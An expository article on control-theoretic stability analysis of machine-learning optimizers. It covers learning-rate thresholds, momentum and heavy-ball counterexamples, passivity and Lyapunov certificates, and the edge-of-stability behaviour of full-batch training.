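# Control-theoretic stability analysis of machine learning training

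## Training as a feedback loop: the ideas and tools needed

Training a machine learning model means adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to lower the loss, a number that measures the model's errors on its training data. An algorithm called the optimizer does this in many small steps. At each step, it uses the current parameters to work out which direction lowers the loss, then moves the parameters some distance in that direction. Because each step starts from the result of the previous one, training is a feedback loop, and like other feedback loops it may settle, oscillate, or diverge.

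Control theory is the branch of engineering that studies feedback loops, such as those in amplifiers and autopilots. Control-theoretic stability analysis applies it to training. The analyst treats the optimizer as a controller with known rules, connects it to the loss function, and works out whether the combined system settles and how fast. In practice, this matters mostly for choosing the step size. Steps that are too short waste computing time, and steps that are too long can wreck a run within a few iterations. For simple loss functions, the theory gives the exact step size above which training becomes unstable. For a neural network with billions of parameters, it gives a weaker result, and how much weaker depends largely on the optimizer and the noise in the data.

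### The loop and its state

Write x for the parameters and f(x) for the loss. The gradient ∇f(x) is the vector of slopes of the loss, one per parameter, and it points in the direction of steepest increase. Gradient descent, the simplest optimizer, steps the opposite way:

xₖ₊₁ = xₖ − η∇f(xₖ)

Here k counts steps and η is the learning rate, the number that multiplies the gradient. Van Scoy and Lessard (2023) explain in *A Tutorial on a Lyapunov-Based Approach to the Analysis of Iterative Optimization* that a larger η generally speeds up convergence, but if η is too large, the algorithm may not converge.

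An optimizer's update rule is a dynamical system that takes a state and returns the next one. The state is everything needed to compute the next step. For gradient descent, this is just the parameters; for optimizers that carry memory from step to step, it also includes that memory. A fixed point is a state that the update leaves unchanged. Gradient descent has one wherever the gradient is zero, which includes every minimum, maximum and saddle point of the loss. Locating the fixed points is therefore not enough to predict where training will settle; we also need to know whether nearby states move towards each one or away from it.

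Lessard, Recht and Packard (2014), in *Analysis and Design of Optimization Algorithms via Integral Quadratic Constraints*, split the loop into two blocks. The optimizer block takes in gradients and outputs parameters, and it is linear for gradient descent and its momentum variants. The gradient block takes in parameters and outputs a gradient, and it contains all the complexity of the model and the data. Control theorists call a known linear system connected in feedback with a poorly known nonlinear one a Lur'e problem.

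### A loss with one parameter

Take the loss f(x) = λx²/2, a parabola with curvature λ. Its gradient is λx, so gradient descent becomes

xₖ₊₁ = (1 − ηλ)xₖ

Each step multiplies x by the same number. The parameter shrinks towards the minimum at zero only if that number lies strictly between −1 and 1, and for positive η and λ this means ηλ < 2. With λ = 20 the limit falls at η = 0.1. Starting from x = 1, where the loss is 10:

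| η | Multiplier | x after 1, 2 and 3 steps | x after 10 steps | Loss after 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.09 | −0.8 | −0.8, 0.64, −0.512 | 0.107 | 0.115 |
| 0.11 | −1.2 | −1.2, 1.44, −1.728 | 6.19 | 383 |

At η = 0.05, the first step lands exactly on the minimum. At 0.09, every step overshoots the minimum but ends a fifth closer to it than it started. At 0.11, every step also overshoots but ends a fifth farther away, so the run diverges. This happens because the steps are too long for the curvature, even though each one is taken in the right direction.

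With many parameters, curvature is described by the Hessian, the matrix of all second derivatives of the loss. If the loss is quadratic, the Hessian's eigenvectors give perpendicular directions that do not interact, and the calculation above applies along each one, with that direction's eigenvalue in place of λ. If ηλ exceeds 2 in even one direction, the run diverges. Stability therefore depends on the largest eigenvalue, called the sharpness S, and the stability threshold for gradient descent is S = 2/η.

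The speed of convergence also depends on the smallest curvature, m. If L is the largest curvature, each step multiplies the error, in the worst case, by the larger of |1 − ηm| and |1 − ηL|. Lessard (2022), in *The Analysis of Optimization Algorithms*, gives several derivations of this bound. The learning rate η = 2/(L + m) minimizes the factor, reducing it to (κ − 1)/(κ + 1), where κ = L/m is the condition number. For L = 20 and m = 0.2 the factor is 0.98, and cutting the error tenfold takes about 115 steps. Progress along the flat direction is very slow because the steep direction limits the learning rate.

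Neural-network losses are not quadratic. Close to a fixed point x\*, however, a smooth loss looks nearly quadratic, and one can replace the update by its best linear approximation there. This is linearization, and for gradient descent it gives

xₖ₊₁ − x\* ≈ (I − ηH)(xₖ − x\*)

where H is the Hessian at x\* and I the identity matrix. An optimizer with memory produces a larger matrix, but the test is the same: a linear system converges from every start exactly when the largest absolute value among the matrix's eigenvalues, its spectral radius, is below 1. Researchers who study real training runs often do something looser. They take a checkpoint where the gradient is not zero, hold the curvature fixed at its current value, and analyse that frozen quadratic model in place of the true loss.

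### Momentum and Adam

Momentum is the standard remedy for slow progress along flat directions. Polyak (1964), in *Some methods of speeding up the convergence of iteration methods*, introduced the version that goes by the name heavy-ball:

xₖ₊₁ = xₖ − η∇f(xₖ) + β(xₖ − xₖ₋₁)

The last term adds a fraction β, commonly 0.9, of the previous step. The name comes from physics. In course notes from 2026, Davenport and Romberg derive the rule by discretizing the motion of a mass sliding downhill with friction. The state is now the pair (xₖ, xₖ₋₁), so parameters that reach the minimum while still moving are not at a fixed point and continue past it.

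Lecture slides from the University of Toronto have the same rule in terms of a velocity v:

vₖ₊₁ = βvₖ − η∇f(xₖ), then xₖ₊₁ = xₖ + vₖ₊₁

In this form, the gradient is multiplied only by η, so under a constant gradient g the velocity builds up to −ηg/(1 − β), which at β = 0.9 is ten times the gradient-descent step. This convention, which Polyak's heavy-ball method also uses, is called unnormalized momentum. Other authors, and some software, use normalized momentum, which also multiplies the incoming gradient by (1 − β), so that the momentum term is a true average of past gradients and no build-up occurs. The two are the same algorithm with the learning rate rescaled by 1 − β. At β = 0.9, a normalized learning rate of 0.1 equals an unnormalized rate of 0.01, so a threshold quoted without its convention can be off by a factor of ten.

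Adam, which Diederik Kingma and Jimmy Ba introduced in 2014, keeps two running averages for each parameter, one of the gradient g and one of its square:

aₖ₊₁ = β₁aₖ + (1 − β₁)gₖ

qₖ₊₁ = β₂qₖ + (1 − β₂)gₖ²

xₖ₊₁ = xₖ − η âₖ₊₁ / (√q̂ₖ₊₁ + ε)

Adam applies these operations to each parameter separately. The hats mark averages that have been divided by 1 − β₁ᵏ⁺¹ and 1 − β₂ᵏ⁺¹, respectively, to correct for starting at zero, and the tiny constant ε prevents division by zero. Adam's momentum is normalized. Its distinctive feature is the division by √q̂, which gives a parameter with large gradients a small effective learning rate and, under a steady gradient, keeps the step close to η whatever the gradient's size. The state holds three numbers per parameter and a step counter.

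That division also makes the optimizer block nonlinear, so Adam no longer fits the two-block picture. Even a preset learning-rate schedule makes the block change over time. Lessard notes that the general theory still applies to such cases in principle. The quick eigenvalue test requires an approximation, usually holding q fixed temporarily, which reduces Adam to momentum with a different learning rate for each parameter.

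### Three kinds of tool

The tools for analysing such loops are much older than deep learning. In 1892 Aleksandr Lyapunov set out the energy argument now known as Lyapunov's method. In 1944 A. I. Lur'e and V. N. Postnikov studied linear systems connected to an uncertain nonlinearity, seeking guarantees that would hold for a whole range of nonlinearities. Lessard and colleagues recount that engineers in the 1960s and 1970s favoured frequency-based tests because they could check them on a graph; computers later made numerical search practical. Yakov Tsypkin was already drawing parallels between optimizers and control systems around 1970, and Polyak's textbook on optimization has a chapter on Lyapunov's method. *Lyapunov Functions* (2017), by Polyak and Pavel Shcherbakov, brings an idea from optimization to differential equations by estimating how fast solutions converge.

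**Lyapunov functions.** A Lyapunov function is an energy-like quantity that is positive away from the fixed point and falls at every step. If one exists, the system must settle. The obvious candidate is the loss, and for momentum the loss does not work. Run heavy-ball on the parabola with λ = 20, η = 0.05 and β = 0.9, starting at rest from x = 1. The parameter goes 1, 0, −0.9, −0.81, and the loss goes 10, 0, 8.1, 6.6. A loss that jumps from 0 to 8.1 looks like trouble. But consider

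V = xₖ² − 0.9xₖxₖ₋₁ + 0.9xₖ₋₁²

V takes the values 1, 0.9, 0.81, 0.729, and substituting the update into the formula confirms that it falls by exactly 10% at every step. V therefore approaches zero, and since it is zero only when both positions are zero, the run converges.

For a linear system, a quadratic Lyapunov function exists exactly when the spectral radius is below 1, and a computer can find it without anyone having to guess its formula. Lessard and colleagues extended this search to non-quadratic losses using integral quadratic constraints, which are inequalities that the gradients of every loss in a chosen class must satisfy.

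**Passivity.** A passive component cannot put out more energy than it has taken in. Formally, the product of its input and output, summed over all steps so far, never falls below some fixed constant. A negative feedback loop settles if it connects a passive component to a strictly passive one, meaning one that always dissipates some energy.

Moalemi and Forbes (2024), in *Input-Output Stability of Gradient Descent*, apply this to gradient descent. The optimizer block is not passive because its output responds to each gradient one step late. To make it passive, they add D times the input to its output and make a matching correction in the gradient block, which leaves the behavior of the whole loop unchanged. The stored energy is x²/(2η), where x is the distance from the minimum. If u is the negative gradient, one step changes the stored energy by xu + ηu²/2, while the supplied energy is xu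 + Du². The optimizer is therefore passive if D is at least η/2. The gradient block stays strictly passive if D is below 1/L, where L now bounds how steeply the gradient can grow with distance from the minimum. Some D meets both conditions only if η/2 < 1/L, that is, η < 2/L.

This argument gives the same limit as the parabola but also covers other losses, including some that are not convex (bowl-shaped), as long as the gradient stays between two straight lines through the minimum. The 2024 proof requires the lower line to have a positive slope. *A Passivity-Based Analysis of First-Order Momentum-Based Methods* (Moalemi and Forbes, 2026) allows that slope to be zero, but assumes that the loss has only one stationary point and that the gradient does not approach zero far from it.

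**Transfer functions.** Frequency-domain analysis tracks signals instead of states. If the input to a linear system is the signal zᵏ, where k is the step number and z can be complex, the output is the same signal multiplied by a factor, apart from transients. This factor, as a function of z, is the transfer function. The signal is constant when z = 1 and flips sign at every step when z = −1. Moving the signal one step ahead multiplies it by z, so the gradient descent update becomes (z − 1)X = −ηG, where η is the learning rate and X and G are the amplitudes of the parameter and gradient signals. The transfer function from gradient to parameters is therefore −η/(z − 1).

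Gradient descent is what engineers call an integrator, because it adds up its input. Hu and Lessard (2017), in *Control Interpretations for First-Order Optimization Methods*, show that the heavy-ball method is the same integrator followed by a filter, z/(z − β). At β = 0.9, the filter multiplies slow signals by 10 and sign-flipping ones by about 0.53, which explains why momentum helps along flat directions without amplifying the zigzag across steep ones.

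A pole is a value of z at which the denominator of a transfer function is zero. The integrator alone has its pole at 1. Connecting it to the parabola, where G = λX, moves the pole to 1 − ηλ. For the three learning rates in the table, the poles are 0, −0.8 and −1.2, the same as the multipliers. A discrete-time system is stable exactly when all its poles lie inside the unit circle, at a distance less than 1 from zero. A negative pole means a sign flip at every step. A pair of complex poles means a slower oscillation. The heavy-ball run above has such a pair at distance 0.95 from zero, and it completes a cycle about every six steps as it decays.

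Curvature plays the same role in training as gain does in an amplifier. *Tannenbaum's gain-margin optimization meets Polyak's heavy-ball algorithm* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) makes this link exact for quadratic losses, showing that choosing a good optimizer amounts to finding the controller that tolerates the widest range of gains.

In continuous time, stability instead requires every pole to lie in the left half of the complex plane, where the real part is negative. If the parameters follow dx/dt = −λx, the solution is proportional to e^(−λt) and the pole is at −λ, so training is stable for any positive curvature λ. This model has no learning-rate limit, so analyzing training in continuous time assumes away the instability shown in the table.

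### Local and global, worst case and typical

A fixed point is locally stable if runs that start close enough return to it, and globally stable if all runs do. Linearization can establish only local stability. For example, when gradient descent with η = 0.1 is applied to f(x) = x²/2 + x⁴/4, the curvature at the minimum is 1 and the multiplier is 0.9, so the minimum is locally stable. From x = 4 the run goes to −2.8, then −0.32, and converges. From x = 5 it goes to −8, then 44, then about −8,479. The 2/L guarantee does not apply because the gradient of this loss grows faster than linearly, so no finite L exists. Heavy-ball can also be locally stable without being globally stable. With the settings that are best for quadratics, it converges locally on any strongly convex loss, but Lessard and colleagues constructed such a loss in one variable, with κ = 25, on which it can fail to reach the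 minimum.

Global guarantees tend to be worst-case bounds. They give a minimum rate at which the error shrinks for every loss in some class and from every starting point, so a particular run can do much better. Lessard ran Nesterov's accelerated method, a relative of heavy-ball that computes the gradient at a point slightly ahead, on two losses with the same L, m and starting point. The error fell at about the guaranteed rate on a quadratic and considerably faster on the other loss. In the faster run, the loss and the distance to the minimum both rose at times, and only the Lyapunov function fell at every step.

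Someone running a training job usually wants to know whether the model, at its current sharpness S, will diverge at the chosen learning rate η. Comparing S with the threshold 2/η gives a prediction, but it can be wrong. Networks can train for long stretches with S hovering around 2/η while the loss keeps falling, a regime researchers call the edge of stability.

A stability guarantee can rule out settings that work. For heavy-ball, the 2026 theorem of Moalemi and Forbes requires η < 2(1 − β)²/(L(1 + β)). At β = 0.9 that is about 0.0105/L, or 190 times less than the 2/L that the same theorem allows for gradient descent. Unnormalized momentum increases the effective step size tenfold at this β, which explains part of the gap but leaves a factor of 19. Moalemi and Forbes also ran heavy-ball on a non-convex test function over a grid of learning rates and momentum values, from several starting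 points each. Every setting inside the guaranteed region converged, and so did many outside it. They call the heavy-ball condition "quite conservative", but a single test function can't establish how conservative it is, because another loss in the class covered by the theorem may require the small step.

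## Momentum on convex problems: certified stability and its limits

A step-size guarantee 190 times stricter than gradient descent's may reflect a weak proof or a real weakness of heavy-ball. The answer is now largely settled for smooth strongly convex losses, which are bowl-shaped functions whose curvature stays between m > 0 and L everywhere. This class includes quadratics as well as bowls whose curvature varies from place to place.

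On quadratics, heavy-ball is very fast with the settings known as Polyak's tuning:

η = 4/(√L + √m)², β = ((√κ − 1)/(√κ + 1))²

In the long run, the error is then multiplied by at most (√κ − 1)/(√κ + 1) per step. At κ = 100 this factor is 0.818, against 0.980 for gradient descent, so reducing the error tenfold takes about 12 steps instead of 115. Optimizers whose number of steps grows with √κ instead of κ are called "accelerated". For about sixty years, it was an open question whether heavy-ball stays accelerated when the loss is not quadratic.

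### Replacing the gradient by inequalities

Lessard and colleagues start with the half of the loop that they know exactly. With state ξₖ = (xₖ, xₖ₋₁), output yₖ and gradient uₖ, heavy-ball is

ξₖ₊₁ = Aξₖ + Buₖ, yₖ = Cξₖ, uₖ = ∇f(yₖ)

A = [1 + β, −β; 1, 0], B = [−η; 0], C = [1, 0]

where semicolons separate rows. With d parameters, each entry multiplies a d × d identity matrix. The search described below can ignore this and treat the problem as if d were 1, so certifying a million parameters costs no more than certifying one.

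If the loss is quadratic with curvature λ, then u = λx and the loop is linear. Its eigenvalues are the roots of z² − (1 + β − ηλ)z + β. For β between 0 and 1, both roots lie inside the unit circle exactly when 0 < ηλ < 2(1 + β), so momentum raises the stability threshold on curvature from 2/η to 2(1 + β)/η. Researchers have since tested this limit on neural networks. Polyak's tuning produces a double root at √β for the flattest direction and at −√β for the steepest, so both converge at the same speed.

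A non-quadratic loss has no such matrix. Lessard and colleagues therefore discard the loss and keep only inequalities that its gradient must satisfy. Let x be the displacement from the minimum. The simplest inequality is the sector bound:

(u − mx)·(Lx − u) ≥ 0

In one dimension, the sector condition keeps the graph of the gradient between the lines u = mx and u = Lx. Any conclusion that holds for all pairs (x, u) in this sector holds for every loss in the class.

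For gradient descent with η = 2/(L + m), the argument fits on one line. Multiplying out the brackets confirms that

|x − ηu|² + η²(u − mx)·(Lx − u) = ((κ − 1)/(κ + 1))² |x|²

The first term is the squared distance from the minimum after the step, and the second is never negative. Each step therefore multiplies the distance by at most (κ − 1)/(κ + 1), the same factor as on quadratics. This bound would hold even if the loss changed at every step, provided the minimum stayed in the same place.

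Momentum needs a computer search. Take V(ξ) = ξᵀPξ as the candidate Lyapunov function, and look for a positive definite matrix P and a number σ ≥ 0 such that

V(ξₖ₊₁) − ρ²V(ξₖ) + σ(u − mx)·(Lx − u) ≤ 0

for every state and every u. Since the last term on the left is never negative, V must fall by at least the factor ρ² per step. The left side is a quadratic form, so the condition only requires that one small matrix have no positive eigenvalue. Finding P and σ is then a semidefinite program, a type of optimization problem over matrices that standard software solves reliably, in this case within 10 milliseconds on a laptop. Repeating the search for different values of ρ gives the best rate that the inequality can certify.

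The sector bound leaves out an important fact, which is that the same loss supplies every gradient. A second inequality puts it back by linking consecutive steps. It concerns the terms

(uₖ − mxₖ)·[L(xₖ − xₖ₋₁) − (uₖ − uₖ₋₁)]

A single such term can be negative, but each is at least qₖ − qₖ₋₁, where qₖ is non-negative and depends only on the loss at xₖ. In a running total the q's cancel in pairs, so with a suitable first term the total is never negative. This condition is called an integral quadratic constraint because in continuous time the running total is an integral. To certify a rate, Lessard and colleagues use a version that gives later steps more weight. V can then rise at individual steps, so it is no longer strictly a Lyapunov function, but it still stays below ρ²ᵏ times its starting value.

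### A failed search and a loss that cycles

Nesterov's method passed this test. The search certified it only up to κ of about 12 with the sector bound alone, but adding the second inequality gave a better rate than Nesterov's own proof. The search certified heavy-ball with Polyak's tuning only up to κ of about 6 with the sector bound alone and about 18 with both inequalities.

A failed search does not prove that the method fails, since a stronger inequality might have succeeded. So Lessard and colleagues looked for a loss with κ above 18 on which Polyak's tuning fails. They found a one-parameter loss with m = 1 and L = 25. Its gradient is 25x below x = 1, x + 24 between 1 and 2, and 25x − 24 above 2, so the loss is a steep bowl with a short stretch of low curvature on one side.

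For these values Polyak's tuning is η = 1/9 and β = 4/9, and on any quadratic in the class the error would eventually shrink by about a third per step. On this loss, a run that starts at rest from 3.3 goes to −3.2, 2.8, 0.36, −1.72 and 2.13, then settles into a cycle through roughly 2.12, 0.65 and −1.80 and never reaches the minimum at zero. All three points lie where the curvature is 25, so small deviations from the cycle die out, as they do near the minimum. The cycle and the minimum are therefore both stable, and where a run ends up depends on its starting point. Starts between 3.07 and 3.46 lead to the cycle, while a start from 3.0 leads to the minimum.

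The numerical limit of 18 was almost exactly right. In 2019 Badithela and Seiler solved the matrix inequality by hand and identified the threshold as 9 + 4√5, about 17.94. *Two Answers on Heavy-Ball Dynamics* (Pasechnyuk-Vilensky and Takáč, 2026) proves that Polyak's tuning converges on the whole class if and only if κ is below this number. Above it, some losses make the error grow exponentially, by a factor that approaches 1.71 per step as κ increases. Even below it, worst-case convergence is slower than on quadratics. Two simple inequalities were therefore enough to determine whether this tuning converges, and the limit on κ comes from the method rather than the analysis.

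### Why no constant tuning accelerates

Lessard and colleagues tried a more cautious tuning than Polyak's, with η = 1/L and the best β they could certify. For large κ, the number of steps grew with κ about as fast as it does for gradient descent.

Goujaud, Taylor and Dieuleveut (2023), in *Provable non-accelerations of the heavy-ball method*, proved that every constant choice of step size and momentum either fails to accelerate on quadratics or cycles forever on some smooth strongly convex loss. They fix a trajectory first, then check whether any loss in the class could produce it.

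The trajectory visits K equally spaced points on a circle, in order. Heavy-ball's update rule then dictates the gradient at each point:

uₖ = [(1 + β)xₖ − xₖ₊₁ − βxₖ₋₁]/η

A theorem from 2017 by Taylor, Hendrickx and Glineur gives the inequalities that a set of points and gradients must satisfy for some smooth strongly convex function to fit them all. There is one inequality for each ordered pair of points, but the circle looks the same from every point, so they reduce to a single condition. With s = cos(2π/K), it is

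(ηm)² − 2[β − s + (1 − βs)/κ]ηm + (2/κ)(1 − s)(1 + β² − 2βs) ≤ 0

A tuning that is stable on quadratics and meets this condition for some K ≥ 3 cycles on some loss. For Polyak's tuning with K = 3, the left side is zero at κ = 9 + 4√5, which recovers the threshold.

Each K rules out a region of tunings, and for large κ these regions together cover every tuning that gives acceleration on quadratics. The remaining tunings have a worst-case convergence factor no better than about 1 − 33/κ. Gradient descent achieves 1 − 2/κ, so heavy-ball might still be several times faster, but its advantage cannot grow with κ. The cycles persist under small changes to the starting point, the tuning and the gradients. Goujaud and colleagues also rule out acceleration on losses with additional smoothness.

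The circle needs two dimensions, so it did not settle the case of losses with one parameter. This gap mattered because Wang and colleagues had claimed in 2022 that heavy-ball accelerates on some non-quadratic losses. According to Goujaud and colleagues, the 2022 proof implicitly assumed that the relevant matrices share their eigenvectors, which is guaranteed only in one dimension.

Fotopoulos, Helcig and colleagues (2026), in *Non-Acceleration of the Heavy-Ball Method in 1D*, closed the gap by rotating the circle through a chosen angle and projecting its points onto a line. In one dimension, checking that a suitable loss exists only requires sorting the points and confirming that the gradient rises at a rate between m and L from each point to the next. Every tuning that cycles on the circle passes this check, so it also cycles on the line. They also found tunings that do not produce any of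 the original cycles but still cycle when the trajectory skips points, for example by visiting every second point of five.

### Rotation and the constant 8

The best worst-case factor over all tunings can be written as 1 − c/κ, where c is at least about 2 because of gradient descent and at most about 33 because of the cycles. *The Optimal Rate Constant of Heavy-Ball Momentum on Smooth Strongly Convex Functions* (Hernanz, 2026) proves that in two or more dimensions c tends to 8 as κ grows. The best heavy-ball tuning is therefore about four times faster than gradient descent. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5.5 produced the paper's mathematical arguments under Hernanz's direction.

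A tuning with no cycles can still be slow if it allows a spiral that shrinks very gradually. Suppose each step rotates x by an angle θ and multiplies its length by r. The update rule then requires a gradient with one component along x and another perpendicular to it. No loss can have a gradient whose perpendicular component points the same way around an entire circle, because the loss would have to rise steadily along the circle and still return to its starting value. But heavy-ball evaluates the gradient only at separate points, and the perpendicular component can reverse between them. Larger rotations leave more room for this reversal.

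Strong convexity limits how far it can go. Set L = 1 and write the gradient's two parts as a|x| and b|x|. For large κ, the spiral can exist if

|b| ≤ a(1 − a) tan(θ/2)

The factor a(1 − a) is largest at a = ½, so rotation is easiest to produce when the part along x corresponds to half the maximum curvature.

Now consider what a fast tuning requires. Once momentum has built up, the effective learning rate is about η/(1 − β). Call it c, still with L = 1. Along the flattest direction the gradient is x/κ, so the error shrinks by a fraction c/κ per step. On quadratics, momentum can raise c to about 2√κ. To see what spirals allow, let δ = 1 − β/r, which is close to 1 − β, and measure the turn by a number w, where 1 − cos θ = 2δw. Hernanz shows that for large κ

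a ≈ 4w/c, |b| ≈ 2√(δw)/c, tan(θ/2) ≈ √(δw)

Substituting these into the condition cancels √(δw) and leaves

c(2w − 1) ≥ 8w²

For w above ½, this means c ≥ 8w²/(2w − 1), whose smallest value is 8, at w = 1. A tuning with c above 8 therefore always has a spiral that decays no faster than 1 − 8/κ per step, while no such spiral can slow a tuning with c below 8.

Ruling out spirals still leaves other slow trajectories possible, so Hernanz also gives a tuning and a Lyapunov function for it. The tuning keeps Polyak's momentum almost unchanged, with 1 − β ≈ 4/√κ, but lowers the learning rate by a factor of about √κ/8, to roughly 32/(L√κ). The Lyapunov function is close to the mechanical energy of a rolling ball, with the loss as potential energy, |xₖ − xₖ₋₁|²/(2η) as kinetic energy, and small corrections involving the gradient. For κ ≥ 400, this proves a convergence factor of 1 − (8 − 64/√κ)/κ on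 the whole class.

The factor of four applies in the limit of very large κ, and the speedup is smaller at ordinary condition numbers. At κ = 100, Hernanz certifies a tuning with c = 5.03, about 2.5 times faster than gradient descent, and numerical searches suggest that no tuning achieves a c above about 5.4.

### Taking the gradient half a step ahead

Nesterov's method has the same memory as heavy-ball but does accelerate on this class. It differs in taking the gradient at xₖ + τ(xₖ − xₖ₋₁) with τ = β, whereas heavy-ball has τ = 0.

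*Exact (Non-)Accelerations of Heavy-Ball Discretizations* (Pasechnyuk-Vilensky and Takáč, 2026) shows that acceleration on the full class requires τ to be at least ½ in the limit of large κ. If τ stays below ½, a tuning that accelerates on quadratics diverges on some other loss. The triple momentum method, published in 2018, has τ approaching exactly ½, and its worst-case rate is the best possible for large κ.

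The half step comes from working in discrete time. The difference between two successive positions gives the velocity halfway between them, so using it as the velocity at either end introduces a timing error of half a step. On a rotating trajectory, this timing error is also an angular error. Evaluating the gradient half a step ahead corrects it, which control engineers would call adding phase lead.

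The table compares the methods at κ = 10,000, using the leading terms of the known rates for Nesterov's method and the triple momentum method. The step counts exclude any initial transient.

| Method | Losses covered | Worst-case factor per step | Steps to cut the error tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | Smooth strongly convex | 0.9998 | 11,500 |
| Heavy-ball, Hernanz's tuning | Smooth strongly convex | 0.99926 | 3,130 |
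| Nesterov, standard tuning | Smooth strongly convex | 0.9933 | 340 |
| Triple momentum | Smooth strongly convex | 0.990 | 230 |
| Heavy-ball, Polyak's tuning | Quadratics only | 0.980 | 115 |

Hernanz's tuning is just as slow on the flattest quadratic as in its worst case. Someone who chose it for safety would need about 27 times as many steps as with Polyak's tuning if the problem turned out to be quadratic.

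### What passivity certifies

The strict guarantee of Moalemi and Forbes comes from a different argument that assumes less. They set m = 0 in the sector bound, which becomes x·u ≥ |u|²/L. This admits some non-convex losses and very flat ones. The proof reuses the correction D from gradient descent, known as a loop transformation, and the gradient block again stays strictly passive if D < 1/L. Only the optimizer's condition changes. The heavy-ball block is passive if

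D ≥ η(1 + β)/(2(1 − β)²)

The right side can be rewritten as a product:

η/(1 − β) × [½ + β/(1 − β)]

The first factor is the effective learning rate, and the second is a delay measured in steps. The delay is the sum of half a step from the integrator, which heavy-ball shares with gradient descent, and β/(1 − β) steps, the average age of the gradients in the momentum term. At β = 0.9 the delay is 9.5 steps, compared with half a step for gradient descent. This ratio accounts for the factor of 19 that build-up does not explain.

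Nesterov's method evaluates the gradient 0.9 steps ahead at this β, which reduces the delay from 9.5 steps to 8.6 but raises the certified limit on η only from 0.0105/L to 0.0116/L. The passivity theorem is a poor guide to which momentum method to use, because it gives the two methods nearly the same limit even though Nesterov's method accelerates on strongly convex losses and heavy-ball momentum cannot.

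The passivity condition is also far too cautious for strongly convex losses. At κ = 10,000, Hernanz's tuning has β = 0.9586 and η = 0.30/L, and it provably converges on the whole class. At the same β, the passivity condition allows only η = 0.00175/L, about 170 times smaller. A condition that Ugrinovskii and colleagues published in 2022 assumes a positive m, but allows a step only about 2% larger. Both conditions rest on the sector bound, which treats each gradient separately, whereas Hernanz's proof also links consecutive gradients. Some loss in the wider class, which includes non-convex losses, may still need the small step.

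The passivity theorem's conclusion is also weaker. By itself, the theorem shows only that the gradient tends to zero, which can also happen on a run that drifts away from the minimum forever. For example, the loss x²/(x² + 1) flattens out far from its minimum. Moalemi and Forbes exclude such cases with their assumption about gradients far from the minimum.

### Neural networks

Neural-network losses satisfy none of these assumptions. They curve downwards in some directions, have many minima, and have no curvature bound known in advance. A certificate for strongly convex losses therefore guarantees nothing about a training run. The counterexamples do not directly apply either, because nobody has shown that a network's loss contains the shapes they depend on. Hernanz notes that the results assume exact gradients and do not directly describe stochastic training of neural networks.

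Gradient errors can make gradient descent unstable even on convex losses. Lessard and colleagues let each gradient be wrong by up to a fixed percentage. With an error of 1%, gradient descent at its fastest learning rate, 2/(L + m), is no longer stable once κ exceeds 100. A gradient that is 1% too large acts like curvature of 1.01L, and at κ = 100 this learning rate is only 1% below the limit of 2/L. The smaller learning rate η = 1/L remained stable at every error level they tried, up to 50%. Mini-batch noise behaves differently from a bounded percentage error, but the fastest learning rate leaves almost no margin for either.

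Worst cases can also be rare. In the κ = 25 example, a run started at 3.0 instead of 3.3 reaches the minimum. Hernanz's slow spirals exist only on losses that have no Hessian at the minimum. If the loss has a Hessian there, a run that gets close to the minimum eventually converges at least as fast as on a quadratic. Momentum can thus work well in practice on problems for which no global guarantee of acceleration is possible. However, the cycles can still occur on smooth losses and keep a run from ever getting close to the minimum.

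The same example shows that sharpness measurements can miss a failure to converge. With η = 1/9 and β = 4/9, the stability threshold 2(1 + β)/η is 26, and the curvature at all three points of the cycle is 25. An engineer who measured sharpness at every step would find it below the threshold, even though the loss kept repeating the values 41, 5, 41.

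## Full-batch gradient descent and the 2/η threshold

The heavy-ball cycle never converges, even though the curvature stays below the threshold. In contrast, the loss of neural networks at the edge of stability keeps falling while their sharpness is at or slightly above the threshold.

*Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen, Kaur et al., 2021) documented this for full-batch training, which computes every gradient on the whole training set. Hardly anyone trains networks this way because it takes so much computation, but it removes sampling noise, so any remaining instability comes from the loop itself.

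### Sharpness climbs to the threshold

Their main example is a small network with two hidden layers of 200 units, trained on 5,000 images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. They used squared-error loss and η = 2/600, which put the threshold at 600, and sharpness stayed below it throughout. After a brief dip at the start, sharpness showed the steady rise called progressive sharpening until the network classified 99% of its training images correctly.

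At η = 0.01 the threshold is 200, and sharpness reached it partway through training. The parameters then began to swing back and forth along the sharpest direction, a little farther each time, as they do on a parabola with ηλ above 2. The swings were too small to affect the loss noticeably for about 215 steps, and then the loss spiked. On the frozen quadratic model, the swings would have kept growing until the run diverged. In the real network, the spike subsided, the loss resumed its uneven fall, and sharpness hovered around 200.

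The 2/η threshold comes from a linear analysis of gradient descent on a parabola, yet it correctly predicts where sharpness stops rising in a network with hundreds of thousands of parameters, across a range of learning rates. The same analysis wrongly predicts that training will diverge.

Choosing a learning rate η small enough to keep the sharpness S below 2/η throughout training can make training much slower. Cohen and colleagues trained a VGG, a convolutional image network, on all of CIFAR-10 with steps small enough to avoid any instability, and its sharpness rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6. Staying below 2/η throughout would therefore require η below 0.0009 and at least 16,622 steps. At η = 0.16, the network finished training in 329 steps. The textbook rule of resetting η to 1/S as S changes also performed clearly worse than fixing η at 1/S for the initial sharpness.

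The best evidence that the learning rate sets the ceiling on sharpness comes from changing the learning rate during training. Cohen and colleagues trained at η = 2/200 until sharpness levelled off at 200, then cut η to 2/300 at step 6,000. Sharpness immediately started rising again and stopped near 300. If it had levelled off for a reason unrelated to the learning rate, the cut should not have made it rise again.

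The pattern held in eleven small architectures, each with two loss functions, as well as in larger image networks and a Transformer trained on Wikipedia text. Momentum changes the threshold to the value given by the quadratic analysis. With mini-batches, sharpness need not settle at any predictable level. Even with full-batch training, wide or shallow networks and networks trained on easy data may sharpen so little that they never reach the threshold. In networks with ReLU units, whose response has a kink at zero, sharpness can begin to plateau slightly early.

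Another exception occurs with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, where sharpness often drops near the end of training. With two classes, each example's contribution to the curvature contains the factor p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the model assigns to the correct answer. This factor is 0.25 at p = 0.5 but only about 0.01 at p = 0.99, so the loss flattens as p approaches 1.

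### Why the run does not diverge

*Self-Stabilization* (Damian, Nichani and Lee, 2023) traces the recovery to the third-order term of the loss, the first term the quadratic model omits. Let x\* be the point where sharpness first equals 2/η, and let e be the unit vector along the sharpest direction there. The displacement a from x\* along e and the excess sharpness y = S − 2/η describe what happens next.

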